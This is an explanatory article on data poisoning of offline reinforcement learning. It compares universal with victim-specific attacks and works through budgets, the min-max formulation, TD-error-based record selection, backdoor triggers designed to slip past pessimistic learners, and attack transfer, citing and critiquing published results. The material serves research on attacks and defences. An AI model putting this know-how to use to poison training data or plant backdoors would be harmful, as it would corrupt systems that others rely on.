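# Universal and victim-specific data poisoning: when an attack transfers across learning algorithms and datasets

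## What separates a universal poisoning attack from a victim-specific one?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it fails or misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished model, because a company can unknowingly train on poisoned data that it downloaded from a public dataset or bought from a contractor, such as a set of recordings. The victim is the learner that trains on the poisoned data, which includes the algorithm, its network architecture and its settings.

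The two kinds of attack differ in how much the attacker can assume about the victim. In a victim-specific attack, the attacker knows the learning algorithm and optimises the poison against it. In a universal attack, the attacker must produce a single poisoned dataset that harms every learner in some stated class, usually because the victim keeps its choice of algorithm private. An unusually explicit statement of the universal problem comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains decision-making systems from recorded data.

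### What a poisoner may want

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers, mostly on image classifiers, and sorts poisoning attacks by aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack causes errors on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor attack makes the model produce a particular outcome when an input contains a trigger pattern, but the model works normally on other inputs.

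All of these aims also apply to systems that act rather than classify. To degrade performance generally, the attacker in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) poses as a data provider and tries to induce a policy that collects as little reward as possible. An attacker who wants a particular behaviour can try to induce a particular policy, an aim that *COPA* (2022) attributes to earlier work by Ma and colleagues on poisoned rewards. In *UBA-ORL* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor using malicious records alongside other records, and the backdoor activates when those other records are later deleted from the trained model.

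How we measure an attack's success depends on the attacker's aim. A degradation attack succeeds when the victim performs badly, whereas a backdoor attack has partly failed if it visibly lowers normal performance. The mathematics below assumes the attacker wants to degrade performance. For other aims, we replace the victim's performance with whatever quantity the attacker wants to reduce.

### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

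In reinforcement learning an agent makes a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$; the environment returns a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. One such record, $(s, a, r, s')$, is a transition. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The learner looks for a policy with a high expected return:

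$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number such as 0.99, makes later rewards count for a little less.

In reinforcement learning, an agent ordinarily gathers its own experience by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which somebody collects a dataset once, using a "behaviour policy" that may be unknown, and the learner trains on it without acting in the environment. This suits medicine and driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. It also helps a poisoner, because the victim gathers no new experience that could expose a false record.

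Most offline algorithms work through value functions. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$; the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. A correct $Q$ satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The amount by which an estimate misses this condition on a recorded transition is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

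$$\text{TD error} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

Training adjusts $Q$ to shrink the square of this error. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, the recorded reward is 1, and the estimates are 50 for the next step and 48 for the current action. The TD error is $1 + 49.5 - 48 = 2.5$, so training pushes the current estimate up. An attacker who changes the reward to $-3$ makes the error $-1.5$, so training pushes the estimate down. The false value then spreads backwards, because transitions that lead into $s$ use $Q(s,a)$ as their next-step estimate. Poisoning that changes only the recorded rewards, as here, is called reward poisoning.

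Even on clean data, the formula can be unreliable, because the action $a'$ comes from the policy in training and the dataset may contain nothing like it. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that we can expect the training objective to be accurate only where the new policy's actions match the recorded ones, and that an offline learner cannot correct its mistakes by trying actions out. Without a safeguard, the algorithm drifts towards actions whose values it has overestimated.

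The standard remedy is pessimism, which means the learner avoids actions that the dataset does not cover. *A Tutorial* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this: subtracting an uncertainty term from the value estimate, and training on a lower bound of the value. With either method, the learner ends up near a supported policy, one whose actions are well represented in the data.

Pessimism matters to the attacker as much as to the victim. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an attacker can steer a learner that gathers its own data away from good behaviour, so that the learner never observes it. In offline learning, the expert's actions stay in the dataset however the attacker changes the rewards. A reward poisoner can therefore change which supported policy looks best, but can't rule out a policy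 by hiding it from the learner.

Eight learners recur as victims or surrogates in this literature. Most of the descriptions follow Prudencio and colleagues. The description of IQL follows *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), and that of ReBRAC follows *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023).

| Learner | How it works |
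|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Copies the recorded actions by supervised learning and ignores the rewards |
| BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) | Samples actions from a model of the behaviour policy, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest value |
| BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) | Keeps to actions the behaviour policy might have taken, without copying how often it took them |
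| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | Pulls down the values of unseen actions and pushes up those of recorded ones |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning) | Estimates the best value among recorded actions and never evaluates an unseen one |
| TD3+BC | Takes TD3, an online algorithm, and adds a penalty for straying from the recorded action |
| AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic) | Imitates recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those that look better than the policy's average |
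| ReBRAC | Extends TD3+BC with separately weighted penalties on the policy and on the value estimate, plus deeper networks and other design changes |

The same false reward can move these learners, or two settings of a single algorithm, by very different amounts. IQL estimates the value of a state with an "expectile", an asymmetric average that a parameter $\tau$ controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the estimate is the plain mean over recorded actions at $\tau = 0.5$ and approaches their maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. If a state has four recorded actions, each worth 10, and the attacker inflates one of them to 30, the expectile rises to 15 at $\tau = 0.5$, 18.75 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 25 at $\tau = 0.9$. Behavioural cloning is unaffected. The definition of "the victim" therefore has to include the settings, because an attacker who knows only that the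 victim runs IQL can't predict exactly what the poison will do.

### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, divide an attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features (the form in which inputs reach the model), the learning algorithm with its training objective, and the parameters learned in training. A white-box attacker knows all four. Their black-box attacker knows only the features, so it collects a substitute dataset, trains a surrogate model on it to stand in for the unknown victim, and computes the poison against the surrogate.

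Papers use "black-box" for attackers with different access to training data. Xu and colleagues also call their attacker black-box, and it has the entire training dataset but doesn't know the victim's algorithm and can't observe its training run. The attacker in Demontis and colleagues' black-box setting doesn't have the training dataset. The attacker in *UBA-ORL* falls between these two, with a 10% sample of a public dataset. Because knowledge of the algorithm is what matters for universal attacks, white-box and black-box below refer to whether the attacker knows the victim's algorithm and parameters.

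Without some limit on the changes, the attacker could replace the dataset outright. Researchers state the limit, or budget, in three ways. Write $\Delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th of $N$ recorded rewards:

- the largest single change, $\max_i |\Delta_i| \le B$;
- the sum of all changes, $\sum_i |\Delta_i| \le C$;
- the share of points changed, that is, the number of non-zero $\Delta_i$ divided by $N$.

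Suppose a dataset has 1,000 recorded rewards, each equal to 1. An attacker who flips the sign of 300 of them changes 30% of the points by 2 each, for a total change of 600. An attacker who subtracts 0.6 from every reward makes the same total change but alters each reward by only 0.6. A victim who looks for extreme values would be more likely to notice the flipped signs, while a victim who checks a few random records against the source would catch the uniform shift immediately.

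Xu and colleagues limit both $B$ and $C$. Their displayed formula writes the $B$ constraint with the symbol that normally counts changed points, but their text and theorem define $B$ as the largest single change. Their main experiments set $B$ to twice the largest absolute reward, which makes sense only as a size. Cinà and colleagues use the percentage of poisoned data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* has the attacker keep both the share and the size of the changes small. Converting one kind of budget into another requires assumptions about the data, which makes attacks harder to compare.

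### The order of the quantifiers

Within a given budget, a victim-specific attacker can use a different poison to harm each learner. A universal attacker must meet a stronger requirement, that a single poison harms every learner, because the attacker chooses the poison before the victim chooses the learner.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the class of learners the victim might use and $F$ the set of poisons within budget. Let $J(A, \Delta)$ be the expected return, measured on the true rewards, of the policy that learner $A$ produces from the dataset with poison $\Delta$. The victim-specific attacker solves a separate problem for each $A$:

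$$v(A) = \min_{\Delta \in F} J(A, \Delta).$$

The universal attacker solves one problem for the whole class:

$$V^* = \min_{\Delta \in F}\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{L}} J(A, \Delta).$$

Xu and colleagues restate the universal problem equivalently as finding the smallest number $V$ for which some poison within budget keeps the expected return of every learner in $\mathcal{L}$ at or below $V$. This minimum, $V^*$, is the most the victim can expect to get under that poison, whichever learner in $\mathcal{L}$ it picks.

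At equal budget the universal attacker can never do better than the victim-specific one, and the proof takes three lines. Fix any learner $A$ and any poison $\Delta$ within budget. The best-scoring learner under $\Delta$ scores at least as high as $A$ does, and $A$ scores at least $v(A)$, because $v(A)$ is by definition the lowest score that any allowed poison can force on it. So

$$\max_{A' \in \mathcal{L}} J(A', \Delta) \;\ge\; J(A, \Delta) \;\ge\; v(A).$$

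This holds for every poison, including the universal attacker's best one, and for every learner, including the one with the highest $v(A)$. Hence

$$V^* \;\ge\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{L}} v(A).$$

The difference between the two sides is how much the attacker loses by not knowing the victim. It is zero only if a single poison can keep every learner's performance at or below what the most resistant learner achieves against poison tailored to it.

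A small example shows how much effectiveness an attack can lose. Two learners are possible victims, and the attacker has three poisons within budget. The entries are the victims' scores after training, on the scale of D4RL (a standard collection of offline datasets), where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The attacker wants low scores.

| Poison | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Guarantee (the higher score) |
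|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| Q | 85 | 25 | 85 |
| R | 50 | 55 | 55 |

An attacker who knows the victim can use P to bring learner 1 down to 20, or Q to bring learner 2 down to 25. An attacker who has to commit in advance does best with R, which guarantees only 55. The victim-specific bound is 25, so not knowing the victim weakens the attacker's guarantee by 30 points. R is the best choice in advance because its worst result is better than the worst result of P or Q, even though it isn't the most damaging poison for either learner. Someone who tested R on learner 1 alone would rank it well behind P.

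The example also shows how the universal criterion favors a guarantee over the best average outcome. Suppose the attacker cares about the average and believes the victim is learner 1 with probability $p$. The expected scores are then $90 - 70p$ for P, $25 + 60p$ for Q and $55 - 5p$ for R. R has the lowest of the three only when $p$ lies between about 0.46 and 0.54. Outside that range, the attacker expects more damage from poison fitted to the likelier learner. With these numbers, a universal attack makes sense for an attacker who knows almost nothing about the victim or who needs the guarantee. With different scores, knowing the victim could hardly matter, as would be the case if R left the learners at 25 and 28. Only experiments can settle which case real learners resemble.

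The inequality compares the best possible poisons from attackers with the same budget and the same access to the data. Finding the best poison for a neural network is a nested problem, in which each candidate poison requires a new training run, so attackers settle for approximations. If a universal attack did more damage than a victim-specific one at the same budget, that would mean the victim-specific poison was poorly optimised, and would not contradict the inequality.

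### A universal claim depends on its class

When $\mathcal{L}$ contains a single learner, the universal and victim-specific problems are the same. Adding a learner to the class can raise $V^*$ or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The strength of a universal attack can therefore be stated only relative to a list or description of the learners it covers.

The class can also be too wide to be useful. Xu and colleagues observe that if $\mathcal{L}$ contains every conceivable algorithm, it contains one that outputs an excellent policy regardless of the data. Poisoning can't change that algorithm's output, so $V^*$ equals the excellent policy's return and every poison within budget is equally optimal.

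The problem also arises with less contrived algorithms. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards, so poisoning them doesn't change its score. Tarasov and colleagues report that it scores 56.9 on D4RL's "pen-cloned" dataset, which records a simulated robotic hand. An attack that changes only rewards, however large its budget, therefore cannot guarantee a score below 56.9 on that dataset against every algorithm in a class that includes behavioural cloning. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can also alter the recorded actions.

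Xu and colleagues respond by restricting $\mathcal{L}$ to algorithms that come within a small margin $\delta$ of the best supported policy, judged by the rewards in the dataset. When the rewards are poisoned, such an algorithm learns a policy that is nearly the best under the false rewards, so the attacker can reason about the outcome without knowing the algorithm. The restriction excludes behavioural cloning, which does not use rewards. This is reasonable, as few people would pick an offline algorithm that learns nothing from rewards when the rewards are any good. But the argument then depends heavily on whether real algorithms meet the condition, and Xu and colleagues concede that the ones they test may not strictly satisfy it.

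### Universal, black-box and transferable

The terms "universal," "black-box" and "transferable" often appear together, but they describe different things. "Universal" is a claim about a class of learners. "Black-box" describes what the attacker knows. "Transferable" means that someone made poison with one learner or dataset, tried it on another, and found that it worked.

Universality and black-box access are separate properties, as the example above shows. R is universal over the class of those two learners, but to find it the attacker needed to know how both respond to every poison, which is close to white-box knowledge of each. Now suppose an attacker can run only learner 1, computes P against it as a surrogate, and releases P without knowing which learner the victim will use. That attack is black-box, but the attacker does not claim that it is universal. Finding out whether P transfers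 to learner 2 requires training learner 2 on it. If learner 2 scores 92 on clean data, a score of 90 after training on P would suggest that the attack failed to transfer.

Observed transfer supports the claim that an attack is universal but doesn't establish it. Demontis and colleagues call an attack transferable when poison developed on a surrogate model also works against the target model, and such experiments cover only the targets tested. A universal claim also covers untested learners, so it needs either an argument about the whole class of learners or a class small enough to test completely. In 2022 *COPA* still listed poisoning an offline dataset regardless of the learning algorithm as an open problem, and noted that Ma and colleagues had designed their attacks for two particular learners. Xu and colleagues describe their policy contrast attack, which makes good policies look bad and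 bad ones look good, as to their knowledge the first universal black-box attack on rewards in general offline reinforcement learning. They support this claim with a theorem for the class they define and tests on a handful of algorithms.

"Universal" can also refer to environments. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calls its backdoor attack universal because it is meant to work across tasks, from video games to stock trading. The attacker has access to the training process while the agent is still gathering experience, and decides which observations and rewards to change after seeing each finished episode. The attacker therefore uses the same method on every task but creates new poison each time, whereas a universal attack on learners has to use a single file written before the victim has chosen anything.

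## How is poison fitted to one known learner?

To fit poison to a known learner, the attacker has to predict how training will respond to each possible change in the data. This gives the attack two levels. At the outer level the attacker chooses the change $\Delta$. At the inner level the victim trains on the changed data, so its final parameters $\theta^*$ depend on $\Delta$. Written out in full, the victim-specific problem from the previous section is

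$$\min_{\Delta \in F} J\big(\pi_{\theta^*(\Delta)}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_A(\theta;\, D + \Delta).$$

Here $D + \Delta$ is the clean dataset with the attacker's changes, and $L_A$ is the training objective of learner $A$. The learner appears only at the inner level, so the attacker needs to know $A$ to solve that level.

Published attacks differ mainly in how they avoid training the victim afresh for every candidate poison.

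### A victim simple enough to solve exactly

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) chose victims whose training reduces to a few equations. Their attacker can change only the recorded rewards and wants the victim to learn a particular target policy, $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker therefore minimises the size of the change, subject to the victim learning $\pi^\dagger$, rather than optimising the outcome within a fixed budget.

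Their main victim is a tabular certainty-equivalence learner. "Tabular" means that the states and actions are few enough to keep a separate value for every pair. "Certainty equivalence" means that the learner estimates a model of the environment from the data, then plans as if the model were exactly right. It estimates the reward $\hat R(s,a)$ as the average of the rewards recorded for that pair, and the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from how often each next state followed. The poisoned rewards must then satisfy two further conditions:

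$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s')),$$

$$Q(s, \pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The second condition makes the target action the best one in every state, by a margin $\varepsilon$ that rules out ties. It also simplifies the first condition, where the planner's maximum over the next actions would otherwise make the problem hard to solve. Because the target action always has the highest value, the attacker can replace the maximum with that action's value. The two-level problem then becomes a single convex problem with linear constraints, and standard software can find its global optimum.

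Ma and colleagues' smallest example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The dataset contains one record of each action in each state. Staying earns a reward of 1 and moving earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, while moving once and then staying is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. A victim trained on clean data therefore learns to stay. The attacker wants it to value moving above staying in both states, by a margin of 1.

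Both states have the same value by symmetry, so the choice between the actions depends only on their immediate rewards. Moving earns 1 less than staying and has to earn at least 1 more, which leaves the attacker a gap of 2 to close in each state. The cost in this example is the square root of the summed squared changes, which favours several small changes over one large one. The cheapest poison therefore splits the gap evenly:

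| Record | Clean reward | Poisoned reward | Clean value | Poisoned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, in A or B | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Move, in A or B | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Four changes of 1 each give an attack cost of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the victim now always moves. If the cost were the plain sum of the changes, the attacker could raise both move rewards to 2 and leave the stay rewards alone, which would alter half as many records for the same sum of 4.

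For a tabular victim, Ma and colleagues prove that an attacker can teach any target policy by changing the rewards. They also bound the size of the smallest change needed using only the clean data, so the attacker can estimate it before computing the attack. The bounds can be loose. In this example they are 0.1 and 3.8, and the true value is 2.

### Where the attacker needs to know the learner

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the victim estimates rewards and transitions, including which transition model the victim picks if several fit the data equally well. To see why this matters, suppose that each state in the example instead has 100 records of staying and one of moving. The smallest poison that works on the certainty-equivalence learner now raises the single move reward by about 1.98 and lowers each stay reward by about 0.02, so the learner chooses to move after averaging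 the rewards.

The same poisoned data fails against a pessimistic learner that subtracts $2/\sqrt{n}$ from the reward of any action with $n$ records. This learner subtracts 0.2 from staying and 2 from moving, which leaves about 0.78 for staying and $-0.02$ for moving, so it stays. An attacker who knew about the penalty could include it in the equations, but would have to close a gap of 3.8 instead of 2.

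The learner can also limit which policies the attacker can target. Ma and colleagues' other victim is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It can learn only some of the policies whose actions are a linear function of the state, so the attacker has to pick a target from among these. The attacker also needs a new set of equations. In a test on a simulated vehicle, the attack made the victim learn the target policy and drive close to the attacker's chosen destination. The changes to the rewards across 400 records had a combined size of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards, both measured as the square root of the summed squares.

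That ratio is less impressive than it looks. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and published its reviews. One referee thought it fairly obvious that full control over the rewards gives control over the policy, and noted that adding a large constant to every reward changes such a ratio without changing the policy. Another referee criticised the very small test problems and asked whether the method could scale.

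### Differentiating through a neural network's training

Neural networks don't have equations that the attacker can solve in this way, but calculus offers a substitute. When training has converged, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is zero. If the attacker changes the poison slightly, the parameters must shift until the gradient is zero again. The implicit function theorem gives the size of that shift:

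$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\Delta} = -H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L_A}{\partial \theta\, \partial \Delta},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. With this derivative the attacker can improve the poison step by step instead of trying candidates blindly. Both factors come from the victim's own loss. (Attacks based on gradient alignment avoid $H$ and try to steer the direction of individual training steps.)

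*Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* (Yu, Kang and Zhang, preprint of a 2024 paper) applies this to CQL, which lowers the values of unseen actions. The attacker wants a policy that performs normally after offline training but deteriorates when the victim fine-tunes it by acting in the environment. The poisoned rewards raise the values of actions missing from the dataset, so the fine-tuned policy tries them. Running CQL to convergence before every adjustment would take too much computation, so the attacker runs only a few training steps at a time and approximates $H^{-1}$.

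Yu and colleagues test an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm but not its parameters, and who trains a surrogate CQL learner from a different random seed. They compare this attacker with a white-box one. On Frozen Lake, a small grid game, the surrogate-based poison lowered the return during fine-tuning from 0.65 to 0.3, while the white-box poison lowered it to 0.25. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the surrogate-based poison changed 2% of the transitions and lowered the return from 3,000 to 2,600, while the white-box poison lowered it to 2,000. The surrogate-based poison did nearly as much damage as the white-box poison on Frozen Lake but less than half as much on Hopper, even though the surrogate and the victim ran the same algorithm.

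### Choosing which records to change

Yu and colleagues pick the 2% of transitions at random and optimise only the changes to them. An attacker limited to so few transitions might do better by also choosing which ones to change. Zhou, Man and colleagues, in *Stealthy data poisoning attack method on offline reinforcement learning in unmanned systems*, choose transitions by TD error, then look for small but damaging changes to them. They report an 84% fall in performance at a poisoning rate of 1%.

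The case for TD error rests on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would differ if one training record counted slightly more. Let $\delta_i$ be the TD error of record $i$. If its loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta_i^2$ and the next-step estimate stays fixed, giving the record a little more weight shifts the parameters in proportion to

$$H^{-1}\, \delta_i\, \nabla_\theta Q(s_i, a_i).$$

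A record with a TD error of 6 therefore has twice the influence of one with an error of 3, other things being equal. A record that the value network already predicts perfectly has no influence.

This argument is about giving a record more weight, but a poisoner changes its contents. In the previous section's example, lowering a reward by 4 took the TD error from 2.5 to $-1.5$. Had the error started at 0, the same change would have taken it to $-4$. The error shifts by 4 either way, so the record's pull on the network changes by the same amount. The effect of a small reward change therefore doesn't depend on the size of the original TD error. That size matters more when the attacker changes states or actions, because these changes also alter $\nabla_\theta Q$, which $\delta_i$ multiplies. TD error is a plausible guide to which records matter, but the influence argument doesn't prove that it's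 the right one.

Global Budget Allocation, an attack published in December 2025, uses TD error to decide how much to change each record. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the size of the change to record $i$, the attack in effect maximises $\sum_i |\delta_i|\, \varepsilon_i$ under a limit on $\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2$. The solution is

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda},$$

where the budget fixes the constant $\lambda$. A gradient supplies the direction of each change.

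If four records have TD errors of 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the squared changes can sum to at most 1, the formula assigns changes of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 5 on the attack's objective. Equal changes of 0.5 would score 4.5, and a single change of 1 to the first record would score 4. The proportional rule depends on the form of the limit. With a limit on the plain sum of changes, the attacker would do best to change only the first record, and with a limit only on the largest change, to change every record by the maximum.

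### What the Walker2d results show

Global Budget Allocation was tested against four victims on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot in D4RL. The strongest baseline is a greedy attack, based on Zhou and colleagues' method, that also targets records with high TD errors but caps the change to each one. The figures below are raw returns, averaged over five random seeds.

| Victim | Clean return | Greedy, strongest setting | Global Budget Allocation, strongest setting | Global Budget Allocation, weakest setting |
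|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 929 | 681 (down 81.7%) | 2,693 (down 27.6%) |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 652 | 522 (down 82.5%) | 2,382 (down 20.2%) |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 565 | 411 (down 85.1%) | 2,216 (down 19.8%) |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,291 | 1,197 (down 32.7%) | 1,527 (down 14.2%) |

IQL lost the smallest share of its return. It began with less than half of CQL's return but had the highest return of the four learners at the strongest setting. This fits IQL's design, since IQL never evaluates unseen actions, but a learner that starts with a lower return also has less return to lose.

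For CQL at the strongest setting, choosing which records to change mattered far more than proportional allocation. Gradient-guided changes to randomly chosen records reduced the return from 3,718 to 2,129. The greedy attack reduced it to 929, and proportional allocation reduced it by another 248.

The developers describe each setting with a pair of numbers, from (0.01, 0.5) at the strongest to (0.1, 0.05) at the weakest. The first number is probably the share of records changed and the second the typical size of a change, because Zhou and colleagues' headline result also uses a 1% share. (If the order is reversed, the strongest attack makes tiny changes to half the dataset.) The two numbers multiply to about 0.005 in every setting, so the total change hardly varies, yet the damage to CQL falls from 81.7% at the strongest setting to 27.6% at the weakest. Concentrating the poison on a few records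 therefore seems to do about three times as much damage.

But the attack limits the squares of the changes, and by that measure the settings aren't equal. The size times the square root of the share is 0.05 at the strongest setting and about 0.016 at the weakest. If the most likely reading is right, the strongest setting does about three times as much damage as the weakest, with about three times the budget.

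For CQL at (0.015, 0.33), the greedy baseline lowers the return to 859 and the developers' method lowers it only to 924, which contradicts their claim that the method beats the baseline in every configuration. Their claim that targeting high TD errors beats choosing records at random also fails for IQL at the three weakest settings. At (0.033, 0.15), for example, changing random records lowers IQL's return to 1,496, while the greedy attack lowers it only to 1,608. The table of results gives no spread across the five seeds, so some of these reversals could be noise, but they are still a reason to doubt that a high TD error marks the important records for every learner.

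The description of the experiments also omits whose value network supplied the TD errors. The results describe four fitted attacks if each victim had its own network, but if one network served all four, IQL's smaller loss could partly reflect poor transfer. The work has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its references are wrong. For instance, it credits *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2025) to Xu, Jin and Wang. These mistakes don't affect the measurements, but they suggest hasty preparation.

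Other methods select records without using TD errors. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Man's group has since turned to how well the data cover whole sequences of decisions. In *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each state and action contributes to its trajectory, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among participants. Their method needs no reward signal, and they report that it outperforms earlier attacks under various offline algorithms.

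### Fitting a backdoor to pessimistic learners

TD errors can also guide a backdoor. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the group behind Global Budget Allocation, places its poison in the 5% of transitions with the highest TD errors. It targets CQL, IQL and BCQ, which all avoid actions that the dataset doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leads the three algorithms to discount unusual triggers and implausible actions.

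They design the poison around that caution. The trigger sets one feature of the state to a high but valid value and leaves the related features alone, so each value looks ordinary but the combination is rare. They keep the harmful action close to the recorded one, using a value network's gradient to find a worse action nearby. A high false reward then makes that action attractive whenever the trigger appears.

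The argument about actions follows from how these learners work. The argument about triggers is weaker, because CQL's penalty applies to unseen actions and not to unusual states. The experiments also don't directly test whether pessimistic learners discount unusual triggers, which would require a trigger with extreme values. The comparison trigger instead uses median values, which are more typical of the data, and it was less effective on Walker2d. With the trigger appearing every ten steps, CQL's return fell to 2,741 under the median trigger and to 452 under the new one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the median trigger's problems to the victim confusing it with normal states.

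The evidence for choosing records by TD error is stronger. With the same 5% budget and the trigger every ten steps, CQL scored 2,972 on Walker2d when the poisoned records were chosen at random and 452 when they were chosen by TD error. With the trigger every 20 steps, the scores were 3,290 and 3,166, neither far below the 3,430 that the backdoored policy earned without a trigger. These component tests all used CQL, so they don't show whether TD error is as useful against IQL or BCQ.

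Zhao and colleagues compare the full attack only with BAFFLE, an earlier backdoor attack, which had a 10% budget. With the trigger every ten steps on Walker2d, their attack did more damage to all three victims:

| Victim | Return under BAFFLE, 10% budget | Return under CS-GBA, 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1,336 | 452 |
| IQL | 511 | 141 |
| BCQ | 1,081 | 372 |

BAFFLE does the most damage in some of the Hopper tests. With the trigger every 20 steps, it cut CQL's return to 286, compared with 1,377 for CS-GBA. But the BAFFLE-poisoned policy earned only 951 without a trigger, compared with 1,941 under CS-GBA, so much of the damage was already present without the trigger.

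It's also unclear how closely CS-GBA is fitted to its victims. The abstract attributes the gradient to the victim's value network, while the method section describes a proxy network trained on clean data and calls the attack black-box. The algorithm listing requires a pre-trained policy and value network without specifying which learner produced them. A CQL network used against a CQL victim would give the attacker much of the knowledge a black-box attacker is supposed to lack.

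## When does poison made for one learner harm another?

When an attacker computes poison against a surrogate, the damage to the victim depends on how similarly the two learners respond to the same changes in the data. Demontis and colleagues express this as a formula that suits simple classifiers better than deep networks.

### The first-order account

Let $L(\Delta)$ be the victim's loss, a measure of its error on clean data, after it trains on data with poison $\Delta$. Let $g$ be the gradient of this loss at $\Delta = 0$. It has one entry for each number the attacker can change, and the entry gives the rate at which the victim's loss rises as that number rises. For a small poison,

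$$L(\Delta) - L(0) \approx \Delta \cdot g.$$

The attacker doesn't know $g$ but can compute the surrogate's gradient, $\hat g$. Suppose the budget $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of $\Delta$, the square root of its summed squares. The poison that looks most damaging to the surrogate then spends the whole budget in the direction of $\hat g$:

$$\Delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}.$$

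Putting this into the first equation gives the damage to the victim:

$$L(\Delta) - L(0) \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With a budget of 0.5, a victim gradient of size 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the victim's loss rises by $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. A white-box attacker can use the victim's own gradient, which makes the cosine 1 and the damage 1.0. If the cosine is zero, the poison has no first-order effect, and if it is negative, the poison improves the victim.

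The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate that is easy to damage is no more useful than one that is hard to damage, if their gradients point the same way. The size of the victim's gradient matters, however. Behavioural cloning, for instance, has a zero gradient with respect to rewards, so reward poison can't transfer to it from any surrogate.

The cosine rule applies only to a Euclidean budget. Suppose the attacker can change two numbers, the victim's gradient is (2, 1) and the surrogate's is (1, 3). The cosine is about 0.71, so a Euclidean attacker gets 71% of the white-box damage. If the budget limits only the largest change, the attacker changes each number by the maximum allowed, in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. Both gradients have the same signs, so the attacker loses nothing. If the budget limits the sum of changes, the attacker changes only the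 second number, where the surrogate's gradient is largest. The victim's gradient there is half as large as for the first number, so the attacker gets 50%. How well an attack transfers between the same two learners therefore depends on the budget.

Demontis and colleagues identify three factors that affect transfer. Two are in the formula: the size of the victim's gradient and its cosine similarity to the surrogate's gradient. The third is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample. If the loss varies a lot, the attacker may find a poison that exploits a quirk of one sample, which the victim won't share.

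### What mattered for simple classifiers

Demontis and colleagues tested the account on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained each victim on 500 images and added poisoned images until these made up 20% of the training set. The surrogates were linear and kernel support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression. Each came in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. (Regularisation penalises large parameters, which keeps the learned function smooth.)

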